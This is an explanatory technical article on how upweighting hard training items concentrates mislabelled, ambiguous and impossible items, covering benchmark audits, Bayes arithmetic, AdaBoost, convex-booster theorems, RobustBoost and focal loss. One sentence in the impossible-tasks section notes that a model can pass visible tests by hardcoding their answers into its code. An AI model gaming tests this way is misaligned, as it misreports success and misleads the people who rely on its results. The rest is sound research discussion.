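# How Rewarding Hard Cases Amplifies Label Noise and Impossible Tasks

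## Hard, mislabelled, ambiguous and impossible items

Machine-learning systems learn from items, each of which pairs an input, such as a question or a programming task, with a recorded answer or a test that decides whether an attempt succeeds. The simplest way to train is to count every item equally. Many developers instead upweight the items that a system currently fails, giving them a larger share of the training signal, the reward or the score, because the system has more to learn from those than from items it already handles. But besides difficult items, a system also fails items whose recorded answer is wrong, whose question has two good answers, or whose test no honest attempt can pass, and upweighting gives these items weight that the developer meant for the difficult ones.

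### Four failures with the same mark

Suppose that a single language model attempts four items from published benchmarks, the fixed sets of items with which developers compare models.

In one item, a person who could not find a spoon stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and the model must say what "it" refers to. The correct answer is the coffee, but the model picks the pen. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that most of the models they tested got this question wrong, although the question has no flaws.

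The next item comes from SVAMP, a set of school word problems. Someone has 14 bags of cookies, 28 cookies and 86 candies. How many bags of cookies are there? The model answers 14. The recorded answer is 2, which is the number of cookies in each bag.

MMLU, a large multiple-choice examination for language models, has a question on the perceived corruption of political parties in Ethiopia in 2013. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked the recorded answer against two reputable sources. Our World in Data seemed to support it, while Transparency International's Global Corruption Barometer conflicted with it. The model answers according to the Barometer.

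The last item is a repair to SymPy, a mathematics program, from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The description names one fault in a function, and the model repairs it. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the hidden tests check for the repair of three faults.

| Item | The model's attempt | What the grader accepts | Mark |
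|---|---|---|---|
| Pen and coffee | The pen | The coffee | 0 |
| Bags of cookies | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Corruption in Ethiopia | The answer that fits the Barometer | The answer that fits Our World in Data | 0 |
| SymPy repair | Repairs the fault in the description | Repairs of three faults | 0 |

A training program that relies on the marks receives a zero for each of the four rows, although the model made a clear mistake only in the first. More attempts would not help, because a model that answers consistently would score zero on all ten out of ten attempts in every row. Telling the rows apart requires other evidence, such as expert review.

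A *hard item*, such as the pen question, has a solution and a correct recorded answer, or key, but the current model often fails it. A *mislabelled item*, such as the cookie question, has a wrong key. An *ambiguous item*, such as the Ethiopia question, has more than one answer that competent judges can defend. An *impossible task* is one that no legitimate answer can pass. Mislabelled, ambiguous and impossible items are all *faulty items*.

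The distinction matters because the repairs differ. Vendrow and colleagues could keep the cookie question by changing its key, but they had to discard a problem in which ten cattle stalls become twenty halfway through, because no new key would fix it. Gema and colleagues sorted MMLU's errors similarly, with separate classes for a wrong key, several correct options and no correct option. In one of their logic questions, the key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C wrong, though both mean "F and L and not C".

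Some tasks are impossible because no program can meet their requirements. *Under Pressure* (2026), for example, asked models for a program that sums an arbitrary list exactly, without loops and in a time that does not grow with the list's length. A model can still pass the visible tests by writing their answers into the code. More often, the instructions don't match the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, lists tests that require unstated details, prompts that leave out requirements, and prompts that contradict the tests.

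Ambiguous and impossible tasks are not sharply distinct. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) used simple Python problems with a requirement left out, so that several programs were valid. Such a problem is harmless if the tests accept every valid program. If the tests accept only one, a model can pass by a lucky guess, and whether to call the task impossible depends on how much a competent programmer could infer from the surrounding code.

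### Loss, pass rate, weight and noise rate

In supervised training the model learns to reproduce recorded answers. The *loss* of an item is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the recorded answer. Shu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *CMW-Net*, use the common form, cross-entropy:

ℓ = −log q,

where q is the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer. With natural logarithms, q = 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, q = 0.5 gives 0.69 and q = 0.01 gives 4.6. A model that puts 99% on 14 bags and 1% on 2 therefore has a loss of 4.6 on the cookie question, and the loss would fall if the model got worse at the problem.

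In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts at a problem and a verifier, which is a program or judge, marks each one right or wrong. The *pass rate* p is the probability that the verifier marks one attempt by the current model correct. Because p can't be observed directly, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, estimated it from five attempts per problem on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and from ten on a smaller set of puzzles. Five attempts give only a coarse estimate. A model with a true pass rate of 0.2 on a problem fails all five about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so a problem with five failures may be one the model sometimes solves or one that nobody can solve.

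A *weight function* turns an item's loss or pass rate into its weight. If item i has loss ℓᵢ and weight vᵢ, training minimises the weighted average

(1/N) Σ vᵢ ℓᵢ

over the N items, where vᵢ = w(ℓᵢ) and w is the weight function. Upweighting hard cases means choosing a w that rises with the loss or, in reinforcement learning, falls with the pass rate.

In a single training step, each item pulls the model's parameters in the direction that would make its own recorded answer more probable, and the step follows the sum of these pulls. An item's weight multiplies its pull, so an item with weight 5 acts like five copies of itself and an item with weight 0 has no effect. When two items pull in opposite directions, the result is closer to the pull of the item with the larger weight.

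However, weights do not always change the solution that training eventually reaches. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small image network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but the two rare ones only around step 183. With weights inversely proportional to each digit's frequency, it learned all the distinctions more evenly, by about step 70. In their mathematical model, which has enough capacity to fit every label exactly, weighted and unweighted training converge to the same solution, but the weights change the order and speed of learning. By the same reasoning, a large network that would eventually memorise a wrong label memorises it sooner when that label carries a heavy weight, so stopping early gives less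 protection.

The *noise rate* ε is the fraction of items in a dataset that are faulty. Research on label noise usually counts only wrong labels, and often creates them on purpose. Shu and colleagues, for example, set the rate at 40% in some of their simulations. Natural rates vary widely within a single dataset. Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors, but they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. A subset selected because the model failed on it can have a much higher ε than the full dataset.

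### Why developers reward hard cases

There is good reason to upweight hard items, because a model learns little from items it has already mastered. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

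Pikus and colleagues measured this loss by training each of three models on different tenths of the available problems, with the number of attempts and updates held constant. On GSM8K, the hardest tenth raised test accuracy by 34 to 39 percentage points and the easiest tenth by 3 to 15. For the smallest model, 34% of the training steps on the hardest tenth had a mixture of successes and failures to learn from, compared with under 4% on the easiest. A random tenth was only one to five points behind the hardest on GSM8K, so much of the gap between the hardest and easiest tenths there comes from how little the models could still learn from the easy problems. On the puzzles, which involve tracking objects as they change places, the hardest tenth beat a random one by 4 to 15 points.

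Average accuracy can also hide failures on rare groups. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's digit data, a network that classified every common digit correctly and every rare one wrongly would score 200 out of 220, or 91%. Its balanced accuracy, which weights each class equally, would be 50%. If the rare class is an uncommon disease, balanced accuracy is what matters to a patient. Developers who know the groups can address this by giving rarer groups more weight. If the groups aren't recorded, developers can give more weight to examples with high loss instead, since a model trained on few examples of a group tends to do badly on it. Shu and colleagues point out that researchers on noisy labels do the opposite, reducing the weight of high-loss examples because they take high loss as a sign of a wrong label. Both inferences are sensible, and in a dataset with rare groups and wrong labels, high loss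 could indicate either.

Hard tasks are also useful for measurement, because success at work that every system can do says little about what a particular system is capable of. Vendrow and colleagues describe benchmarks on which models once failed most tasks but eventually scored above 90%, after which developers moved on to harder ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. By then, the tasks that still separated strong systems were mostly ones that some of them failed. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation, but it still called for new benchmarks that are difficult. A buyer of training data has a similar reason to pay more for problems that current models cannot do.

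### Weighting, selection and payment

Developers put these reasons into practice in three main ways, and a faulty item does different damage in each.

With continuous weighting, every item stays in training and its weight rises smoothly with its loss. Shu and colleagues include boosting and focal loss as examples of this approach. A faulty item accounts for a larger share of each training step, but the sound items still counteract its effect.

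Selecting a hard subset replaces the smooth curve with a cutoff, keeping only items above a threshold of difficulty. The hardest tenth in the experiments by Pikus and colleagues is one such subset, and hard mining produces another by keeping the examples with the highest loss. Each faulty item selected takes the place of a sound one. Hard selection can also reduce accuracy when the labels are correct. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018) compared several methods on images of the digits 4 and 9, with up to 200 images of 9 for every image of 4. At that ratio, the paper's own method, which keeps any example that helps on a separate validation set, lost only about 2 points of accuracy, while hard mining and the other standard remedies did far worse.

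One form of the reward counts only items that a fixed baseline model fails. Pikus and colleagues applied a similar principle to training data, selecting problems that the untrained model solved less than a quarter of the time. On GSM8K, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 84% after training on those problems, 70% after training on the rest and 77% after training on everything. On the object-tracking puzzles, however, an 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better with the full set. When people or programs are rewarded for writing new items, this rule, unlike the other two forms, gives them an incentive to write easy sums with wrong answer keys, because the baseline is marked wrong on them too and they take less effort to write than hard problems.

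### Difficulty changes, a wrong key does not

How hard an item is depends on the model. Vendrow and colleagues found that three models, when asked which of two events happened second, named the first event more than 85% of the time, while other models had no trouble with the format. Pikus and colleagues saw the same dependence in training. On the easiest tenth of GSM8K, one of their stronger models had something to learn from in about 4% of steps, compared with 21% for Llama-3.1-8B, which started from a much lower score.

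The relation also changes as a model learns. When training helps with a hard item, the model goes from rarely solving it to often solving it. The item's loss falls, and so does its weight if the weighting rule tracks the current model. But as the model gets better at arithmetic, it more reliably gives the correct answer of 14 to the cookie question, so its pass rate against the wrong key of 2 falls towards zero and the question's weight stays high.

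Memorisation can break this pattern by making a faulty item stop looking hard even though nobody has repaired it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that reviewers had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the software's release notes.

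### Disagreement that is not error

Some items have no single right answer. Researchers call it human label variation when annotators, the people who supply the labels, give the same item different but plausible labels. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate this variation from mistakes. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and gave a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who wrote each one. The study counts a label as an error if the people who gave it no longer accept any of their own reasons for it.

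In one of the clear cases, the text said that little effort had gone into converting local inhabitants despite the Jesuit presence in Asia. The claim was that the Jesuits helped to convert them. One annotator had marked the claim as following from the text, but in the second round all four annotators rejected the reason given for that label. In a less clear case, the text said that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the claim was that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither", because the text gives no upper limit. A third chose "contradicts" and later withdrew it, although two colleagues still found the reason sensible. The study's rule counts the withdrawn label as an error, although it would be valid if judged by the annotator's peers.

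Before the second round, the 500 items had 878 different labels between them. After annotators reviewed their own reasons, 749 remained, or 1.5 per item, and the stricter test of peer approval left 642. The items came from a pool chosen for disagreement, so these figures do not describe ordinary datasets, but they show that mistakes and legitimate variation can occur in the same items. Adding annotators does not remove the disagreement either. In ChaosNLI, an earlier project that collected 100 labels for each of about 3,000 items, the variation persisted on most of them. *EVADE* (2025) also cites earlier work in which disagreement on this task was often systematic, rather than scattered as careless mistakes would be.

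A loss computed against one recorded label ignores disagreement between judges. Suppose 60% of competent judges say "neither" and 40% say "contradicts", and the dataset stores one judge's label. A model that matches the judges exactly gives the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Its loss is 0.51 if the stored label is "neither" and 0.92 if it is "contradicts", while a mastered item with one clear answer has a loss close to zero. A weight function that rises with loss therefore gives the ambiguous item extra weight, even though the model has nothing left to learn about how people read the sentence.

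## Why selection by failure collects errors

A developer who wants to train a model on its weaknesses first has to collect the items it fails. A large share of those items can be faulty even when very few items in the dataset are, and Bayes' rule gives that share.

### The share of faulty items among failures

Let ε be the noise rate, a the probability that the model fails a faulty item, and b the probability that it fails a sound one. A fraction εa of all items are faulty and failed, and a fraction (1 − ε)b are sound and failed. The share of faulty items among the failures is therefore

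P(faulty | failed) = εa / (εa + (1 − ε)b).

The same result is easier to use as odds, meaning the number of faulty items for each sound one:

odds among failures = ε/(1 − ε) × a/b.

Selecting the items a model fails multiplies the odds that an item is faulty by a/b, where a is the model's failure rate on faulty items and b is its failure rate on sound ones. If the model fails faulty items ten times as often as sound ones, the odds rise tenfold.

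Suppose a dataset has 10,000 items, 200 of them mislabelled (ε = 2%), and a model fails 95% of the mislabelled items and 8% of the 9,800 sound ones. It then fails 190 mislabelled items and 784 sound ones, so mislabelled items make up 19.5% of its 974 failures. If further training lowers the failure rate on sound items to 1%, only 98 sound items remain among the failures, and mislabelled items make up 190 of 288, or 66%.

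| Failure rate on sound items | Sound items failed | Mislabelled items failed | Mislabelled share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 784 | 190 | 19.5% |
| 4% | 392 | 190 | 32.6% |
| 2% | 196 | 190 | 49.2% |
| 1% | 98 | 190 | 66.0% |
| 0.5% | 49 | 190 | 79.5% |

The problem grows as the model improves, although the dataset contains no more errors than before, because the hard items leave the pool of failures and the wrong keys stay. At a failure rate of 8%, the pool has about four sound items for every mislabelled one. At 1% it has about two mislabelled items for every sound one. (The same arithmetic makes failures a good place to look for errors, since a reviewer who checked only the first 974 would find 190 of the 200.)

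The form of upweighting determines how much of this reaches the training signal. If failed items have weight 5 and all others weight 1, the mislabelled items carry 6.9% of the total weight at the 8% failure rate and 8.6% at the 1% rate. These shares are several times their 2% share of the dataset but far below their share of the failures, because the thousands of items that the model passes still count towards the total. A fixed subset such as the hardest tenth always contains 1,000 items, so the 200 mislabelled items can never make up more than 20% of it. A reward that counts only failed items has neither limit, so the last column of the table applies to it in full.

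### When the share does not grow

The share keeps rising only if the model still fails the faulty items as it learns the sound ones. A model that guesses at random among four options fails 75% of items whether their keys are right or wrong, so a/b is 1 and errors are as common among its failures as in the whole dataset. They become more common among the failures only once the model knows something about the subject.

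Memorising wrong keys lowers a, the failure rate on mislabelled items. Suppose the model in the example has memorised 150 of the 200 wrong keys and fails the other 50. With 98 failures on sound items, mislabelled items make up 50 of the 148 failures, or 34%, down from 66%. A developer who tracks this share on the training data could mistake the drop for progress, when the model has in fact learned wrong answers.

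Some wrong keys also match the model's own mistakes. The person who wrote the key may have held a common misconception that the model picked up from its training text, or an earlier model with similar training may have written the key. The model then gives the wrong answer and passes. If it agreed with 100 of the 200 wrong keys and failed the rest, wrong keys would account for about half of the failures at the 1% rate. Selection by failure neither upweights nor exposes these shared errors. If the model later learns the right answers, it starts to fail those items, and their wrong keys enter the pool.

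### Errors that follow difficulty

In the example so far, every item was equally likely to have a wrong key. If wrong keys are more common on difficult items, a developer who concentrates on difficult material starts with higher odds of a wrong key, and selection by failure then multiplies those odds.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 items are advanced problems, and the developer trains only on the ones the model fails. If the 200 wrong keys are spread evenly, 20 of them belong to advanced problems. If wrong keys are more common on harder problems, the number might be 100. As before, the model fails 95% of the mislabelled items.

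| Failure rate on sound advanced problems | Mislabelled share of failures, 20 wrong keys | Mislabelled share of failures, 100 wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7% | 17.4% |
| 5% | 27.9% | 67.9% |

Wrong answer keys are also harder to find on advanced problems. A strong model's failure on an advanced problem is unsurprising, so it gives less reason to check the key than a failure on an easy problem would. If many annotators make the same mistake on the same kind of problem, their wrong keys all train the model toward that mistake, whereas scattered errors partly cancel out.

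It is plausible that people make more errors on hard items. A long proof has more steps to get wrong, and tests for a large change to a program check more requirements that the task description might omit. But a high error rate among the items that models fail is not evidence for this, because the 10,000-item example produces one from errors scattered at random. The high error rate that Gema and colleagues found in MMLU's virology questions is not evidence either, since a subject can have a poor source of questions without being difficult. The correlation between difficulty and errors remains a reasonable assumption without a proper test, which would need an equally careful audit of easy items and a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the recorded answer, such as the time that experts take.

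### How AdaBoost reweights its mistakes

Researchers first studied closely how wrong labels affect upweighting in their work on *boosting*, a family of methods that combine many weak classifiers into an accurate one. The best-known method is AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, it works as follows.

1. Give each of the N training examples the weight 1/N.
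2. Train a simple classifier h, such as a small decision tree, on the weighted examples. Its weighted error e is the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.
3. Give h a vote of c = ½ ln((1 − e)/e), which is larger when e is smaller.
4. Multiply the weight of each example that h got wrong by exp(c) and the weight of each example it got right by exp(−c). Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

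After the last round, the combined classifier adds up the votes, F(x) = Σ cₜhₜ(x), and predicts the sign of F(x). The *margin* of an example with label y is m = yF(x). It is positive if the vote agrees with the label, and its size measures how lopsided the vote was. Step 4 multiplies an example's weight by exp(−c) or exp(c) in every round, so the weight is proportional to exp(−m).

Suppose that each of the first six classifiers has a weighted error of 0.3. Each vote is then 0.42, and a round multiplies an example's weight by 1.53 if the classifier gets it wrong and by 0.65 if it gets it right. The table shows the weights of three examples before rescaling. Every classifier gets the easy example right, and half of them get the hard one right. The mislabelled example is an easy one with a flipped label, so every classifier is marked wrong on it.

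| Round | Easy | Hard | Easy but mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 1 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 1 | 12.7 |

AdaBoost raises the hard example's weight relative to the easy one, as intended, but after six rounds the mislabelled example weighs nearly 13 times as much as the hard one.

This growth can't continue indefinitely. Once the mislabelled examples hold more than 30% of the total weight, a classifier that disagrees with all their labels has a weighted error above 0.3. The next classifier therefore has to reproduce some of the wrong labels to keep its error low. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund, 2014) describes the same sequence, in which flipped labels get large weights because their margins are negative, and the base classifiers then fit the noise.

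### Boosting and bagging on noisy labels

Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, compared AdaBoost with two alternatives on 33 standard learning tasks, using decision trees from a program called C4.5 as the base classifiers. The first alternative, *bagging*, trains each tree on a random sample of the examples, drawn with replacement, regardless of which examples earlier trees got wrong. The second chooses each split in a tree at random from the 20 best candidates.

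Upweighting failures worked well with the original labels. AdaBoost was significantly more accurate than a single tree on 17 tasks and significantly less accurate on none. It beat bagging on 8 tasks, lost on 1 and tied on 24. Dietterich cautions that his main statistical test finds differences too readily, but the results still clearly favor AdaBoost.

He then took nine of the tasks and changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels to randomly chosen wrong ones. Each cell below gives AdaBoost's wins, losses and ties.

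| Labels changed | Against bagging | Against a single tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5–0–4 | 6–0–3 |
| 5% | 1–5–3 | 3–3–3 |
| 10% | 1–6–2 | 2–3–4 |
| 20% | 0–6–3 | 3–6–0 |

A noise rate of 5% was enough to reverse the ranking of boosting and bagging. At 20%, AdaBoost did worse than a single tree on six of the nine tasks. Dietterich had picked these nine largely because the methods performed differently on them without added noise, so we can't use the counts to estimate how often noise would reverse the ranking on a typical task.

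To find out why, he tracked the weights on a medical dataset called "sick", where 560 of the 2,800 training examples had corrupted labels. The corrupted examples were only 20% of the data but quickly came to hold half of the total weight, so on average each weighed four times as much as an uncorrupted one. This fits the algorithm, because step 4 always gives the latest classifier's mistakes exactly half of the weight. If those mistakes were mostly the corrupted examples, they would hold about half of the weight. The individual trees had error rates of about 45%, close to guessing, and AdaBoost went from the best method on this dataset to the worst.

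Bagging may have performed better because each random sample omits 36.8% of the examples on average. A wrong label that distorts one tree is then missing from many others, so the vote can correct for it. Dietterich offered this hypothesis but did not test it.

His errors were random, so the experiment does not show what happens when errors are more common on hard examples. AdaBoost might give each of those errors less weight. Nearly every classifier misclassifies an easy example whose label has been flipped, which gives the example a large negative margin. Only about half misclassify a borderline example with a flipped label, so its margin stays close to zero and its weight stays modest. The smaller weight would do less damage, but the error would be harder to distinguish from a correctly labeled hard example.

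### What Long and Servedio proved

An obvious weakness of AdaBoost's weight function, exp(−m), is that it has no upper limit. Later methods used gentler functions, such as LogitBoost's 1/(1 + exp(m)), which never exceeds 1. At a margin of −5, AdaBoost's weight is 148 and LogitBoost's is 0.99. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, asked whether any such change could make boosting safe against random label noise.

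Their theorem covers boosters that set their votes to minimise the average of a function φ(m) over the training examples, where m is an example's margin. AdaBoost uses φ(m) = exp(−m), and LogitBoost uses φ(m) = ln(1 + exp(−m)). The weight of an example is the downward slope of φ at its margin. A *convex potential function* is a φ that is convex, never increases, has a continuous derivative that is negative at zero, and approaches zero as the margin grows. Because φ is convex, its slope never gets shallower as the margin becomes more negative, so the weight of an example never falls as its misclassification gets worse.

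For every convex potential function and every noise rate between 0 and ½, the theorem asserts that there are two base classifiers and a set of four labelled examples, two of them identical, such that:

- some weighted vote of the two base classifiers labels all four examples correctly, with a positive margin on each; and
- if noise flips each label independently with probability ε, the booster that minimises the average potential on the noisy data chooses a vote that misclassifies two of the four.

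The result also holds if the booster stops after any fixed number of rounds. If the developer instead limits the total size of the votes, then for any limit, some dataset brings the error as close to one half as desired. In each case the dataset depends on the potential function and the noise rate. Every such booster therefore fails on some dataset, however low the noise rate, but the theorem does not show that it fails on most datasets.

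In the construction, each example is a point in the plane, each base classifier outputs one of the point's coordinates, and all four true labels are positive. One example lies at (1, 0), two at (γ, −γ) and one at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small positive number. A vote that uses only the first coordinate classifies all four correctly.

Without noise, AdaBoost could make the first vote, c₁, arbitrarily large. With 10% noise, one copy in ten of the example at (1, 0) has a negative label, and that copy's potential is exp(c₁), so a large c₁ raises the average potential. For γ = 0.01, the minimum has c₁ at about 1.1, which adds only 0.011 to the score of each of the three small examples. Raising the second vote, c₂, can reduce the average further, because it lifts the score of the example at (0.01, 0.05) five times as fast as it lowers the scores of the two at (0.01, −0.01). At the minimum, c₂ is about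 10.4. The two identical examples then score 0.01 × (1.1 − 10.4) = −0.09, and AdaBoost labels them negative.

The example at (1, 0) is the easiest of the four, and its few copies with flipped labels are enough to make AdaBoost misclassify the two examples with the smallest margins. AdaBoost is trained on the full noisy distribution, so more data of the same kind would not help. Long and Servedio also ran a version with 21 yes-or-no features and 10% noise. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, another booster with a bounded weight function.

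### The dispute over what the theorem blames

In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) argue that the theorem's result also depends on the model, which is left out when researchers take the theorem to mean that noise defeats boosting with any convex potential. Many researchers had read it that way. The boosters in the theorem can produce only linear separators, which are weighted sums of the base classifiers. The published version of the paper is titled *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters Irrespective of Model Choice* (2023).

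Their argument starts from the best forecast under 10% noise, which gives each of the four examples a 90% chance of a positive label and classifies them all correctly. Common losses such as the logarithmic loss are *proper*, meaning that forecasting the true probability minimises the expected loss. A booster that minimises a proper loss should therefore find the 90% forecast, but Long and Servedio proved that the booster gets half the examples wrong.

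This happens because a linear separator can't express the forecast. It would need to give the same moderate score to (1, 0), (0.01, −0.01) and (0.01, 0.05), but any weighted sum of the coordinates that gives the first point a moderate score gives the other two either scores near zero or scores of opposite sign. A decision tree with a single leaf can express the forecast by outputting 90% everywhere, and it makes no mistakes because all four true labels are positive.

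Mansour and colleagues built a booster that follows Long and Servedio's general recipe but can produce several kinds of model. On the noisy data, its decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers reached the best possible forecast with all four losses tested, three of them standard. Its linear separators were no more accurate than a coin toss once γ was small enough. Using a loss that treats the two classes differently did not prevent this.

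Long and Servedio had anticipated part of this. They wrote that in their construction a linear booster must make either many errors with small penalties or a few with large ones, and that an unrestricted model could avoid this trade-off by making every prediction with equally low confidence. They also pointed to boosters that route examples through a branching series of tests and tolerate random noise at any rate below ½. The disagreement is therefore more about how other researchers summarised the theorem than about the theorem itself.

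The reply only partly reassures a developer with real data. Its guarantee assumes training on the whole domain, and its noisy dataset contains several correctly labelled copies of each example for every flipped one, so a leaf of a tree can go with the majority. In most datasets each input occurs once, so a flexible model can put a mislabelled example in its own leaf and reproduce the wrong label. Dietterich's base classifiers were full decision trees, and 20% noise still badly hurt AdaBoost's performance on several tasks. Long and Servedio's linear boosters fail because they can't fit even the correct labels, while a flexible model can fail because it fits the wrong labels as well as the correct ones. Mansour and colleagues blame the model only in part. They accept that a developer who needs a linear separator, for example because it is easy to interpret, may have to give up a convex loss.

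### Boosters that give up on hopeless points

Yoav Freund, one of AdaBoost's inventors, gave up convexity instead. His boosters give high weight to examples near the boundary between the classes and low weight to those far on the wrong side. In an early version, Boost-by-Majority, the developer fixed the number of rounds in advance. As the end approached, the algorithm reduced the weight of examples so far on the wrong side that the remaining rounds were unlikely to correct them.

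*An Adaptive Version of the Boost by Majority Algorithm* (Freund, 2001) introduced BrownBoost, which does not require the number of rounds to be set in advance. It uses the mathematics of Brownian motion to treat boosting as infinitely many tiny steps, and it runs on an internal clock instead of a count of rounds. The developer sets an error goal, the fraction of training examples that the algorithm may abandon. With an error goal of zero, BrownBoost becomes AdaBoost, so using AdaBoost can be seen as assuming that every training label is correct and learnable.

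Freund (2009), in *A more robust boosting algorithm*, added a further version, RobustBoost, whose weight function is a bell curve:

w(m, t) = exp(−(m − μ(t))² / 2σ(t)²).

Here t is the clock, which runs from 0 to 1, μ(t) is the margin with the highest weight, and σ(t) is the width of the curve. The curve is wide at first, so examples on the wrong side still get meaningful weight. With the settings Freund used in one test, the curve ends with its peak at a margin of zero and a width of 0.1. An example with a margin of −0.5 then has about four millionths of the peak weight, whereas AdaBoost would give it more weight than an example on the boundary.

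He tested the algorithms on the 21-feature problem with 10% of the labels flipped. Measured against the correct labels, AdaBoost had an error of 24.3% and LogitBoost 22.6%. RobustBoost had an error of 5.5%, which fell to 0.9% when it was also set to target a margin above zero. On a second artificial problem, where the base classifiers could only approximate the right answer, the differences were smaller, with errors of 11.5% for AdaBoost, 7.1% for LogitBoost and 4.3% for RobustBoost. The first problem was designed to defeat convex boosters, so the second is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

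However, the error goal has to be close to the true noise rate. Cheamanunkul and colleagues ran both of Freund's later algorithms on the 21-feature problem with the goal set two percentage points below or above the true rate. With 20% noise, both algorithms ended with a 34% error against the correct labels when the goal was 18%, and no errors when it was 22%. Because developers seldom know the noise rate that precisely, Cheamanunkul and colleagues propose starting with a goal of zero and raising it slightly whenever the algorithm gets stuck.

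With that adjustment, the authors compared the methods on Satimage, a satellite dataset. Each score below is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Training data | AdaBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,504 examples, no added noise | 0.983 | 0.977 | 0.976 |
| 4,504 examples, 20% noise | 0.968 | 0.975 | 0.972 |
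| 1,126 examples, 20% noise | 0.946 | 0.961 | 0.966 |

Giving up on examples helped when labels were wrong, especially when there were few correctly labeled examples to offset them. On the larger set without added noise, it slightly reduced accuracy. A large negative margin shows that the current classifier's prediction contradicts an example's label, but the label may still be right, so an algorithm that gives up on such examples will sometimes discard a hard one it could have learned.

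## Focal loss and hard-example mining

AdaBoost updates the weights of its training examples once per round, after training a classifier. A neural network learns from many small batches, so developers usually build the weighting into the loss function or choose which items in each batch the network learns from. The best-known versions of both techniques come from object detection, the task of finding and naming the objects in an image.

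### Focal loss and its purpose

A one-stage object detector divides an image into about 100,000 overlapping boxes and decides whether each one contains an object. There may be a thousand background boxes for every object. The detector soon becomes confident that a patch of sky is background, but the box still has a small loss, and the small losses of all the background boxes can add up to more than the losses on the objects.

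Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, dealt with this by multiplying cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident:

FL = −(1 − p)^γ log p.

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, not a pass rate, and γ controls how strongly the loss down-weights easy items. With γ = 0, focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, which worked best in the paper's experiments, the loss is 1/100 of cross-entropy at p = 0.9 and 1/4 of it at p = 0.5. The factor (1 − p)^γ never exceeds 1, whereas AdaBoost's weights have no upper limit.

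On COCO, a standard detection dataset, replacing a cross-entropy loss that already weighted the two classes differently with focal loss raised average precision from 31.1 to 34.0. (Average precision is a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms.) Lin and colleagues describe focal loss as playing the "opposite" role to a robust loss, which reduces the influence of outliers, the examples with large errors.

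### What happens to the gradient

The effect on wrong labels depends on how strongly each item pulls on the model. A two-class model computes a raw score x, called the logit, and converts it to a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). An item's pull is the size of the slope of its loss with respect to x. The cross-entropy loss is −log p, which has slope −1/p with respect to p. Since p changes with x at the rate p(1 − p), the pull is 1 − p.

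For focal loss, the product rule gives the slope with respect to p as

γ(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p − (1 − p)^γ / p.

Multiplying by p(1 − p) and dropping the sign gives the size of the pull:

(1 − p)^γ (1 − p − γp log p).

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 items with γ = 2, the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9 on 950 easy items, 0.3 on 40 hard items and 0.01 on 10 mislabelled items.

| Items | Pull of each, cross-entropy | Pull of each, focal loss | Share of total, cross-entropy | Share of total, focal loss |
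|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 easy | 0.100 | 0.003 | 71.5% | 6.7% |
| 40 hard | 0.700 | 0.697 | 21.1% | 67.6% |
| 10 mislabelled | 0.990 | 1.061 | 7.4% | 25.7% |

Under focal loss, the mislabelled items' share of the total gradient rises from about 7% to about 26%, although the gradient from each one grows by only 7%. The hard items' share also more than triples. Both shares rise because focal loss almost eliminates the gradient from easy items. The balance between mislabelled and hard items hardly changes, since the gradient from a mislabelled item is 1.41 times as large as that from a hard one under cross-entropy and 1.52 times as large under focal loss.

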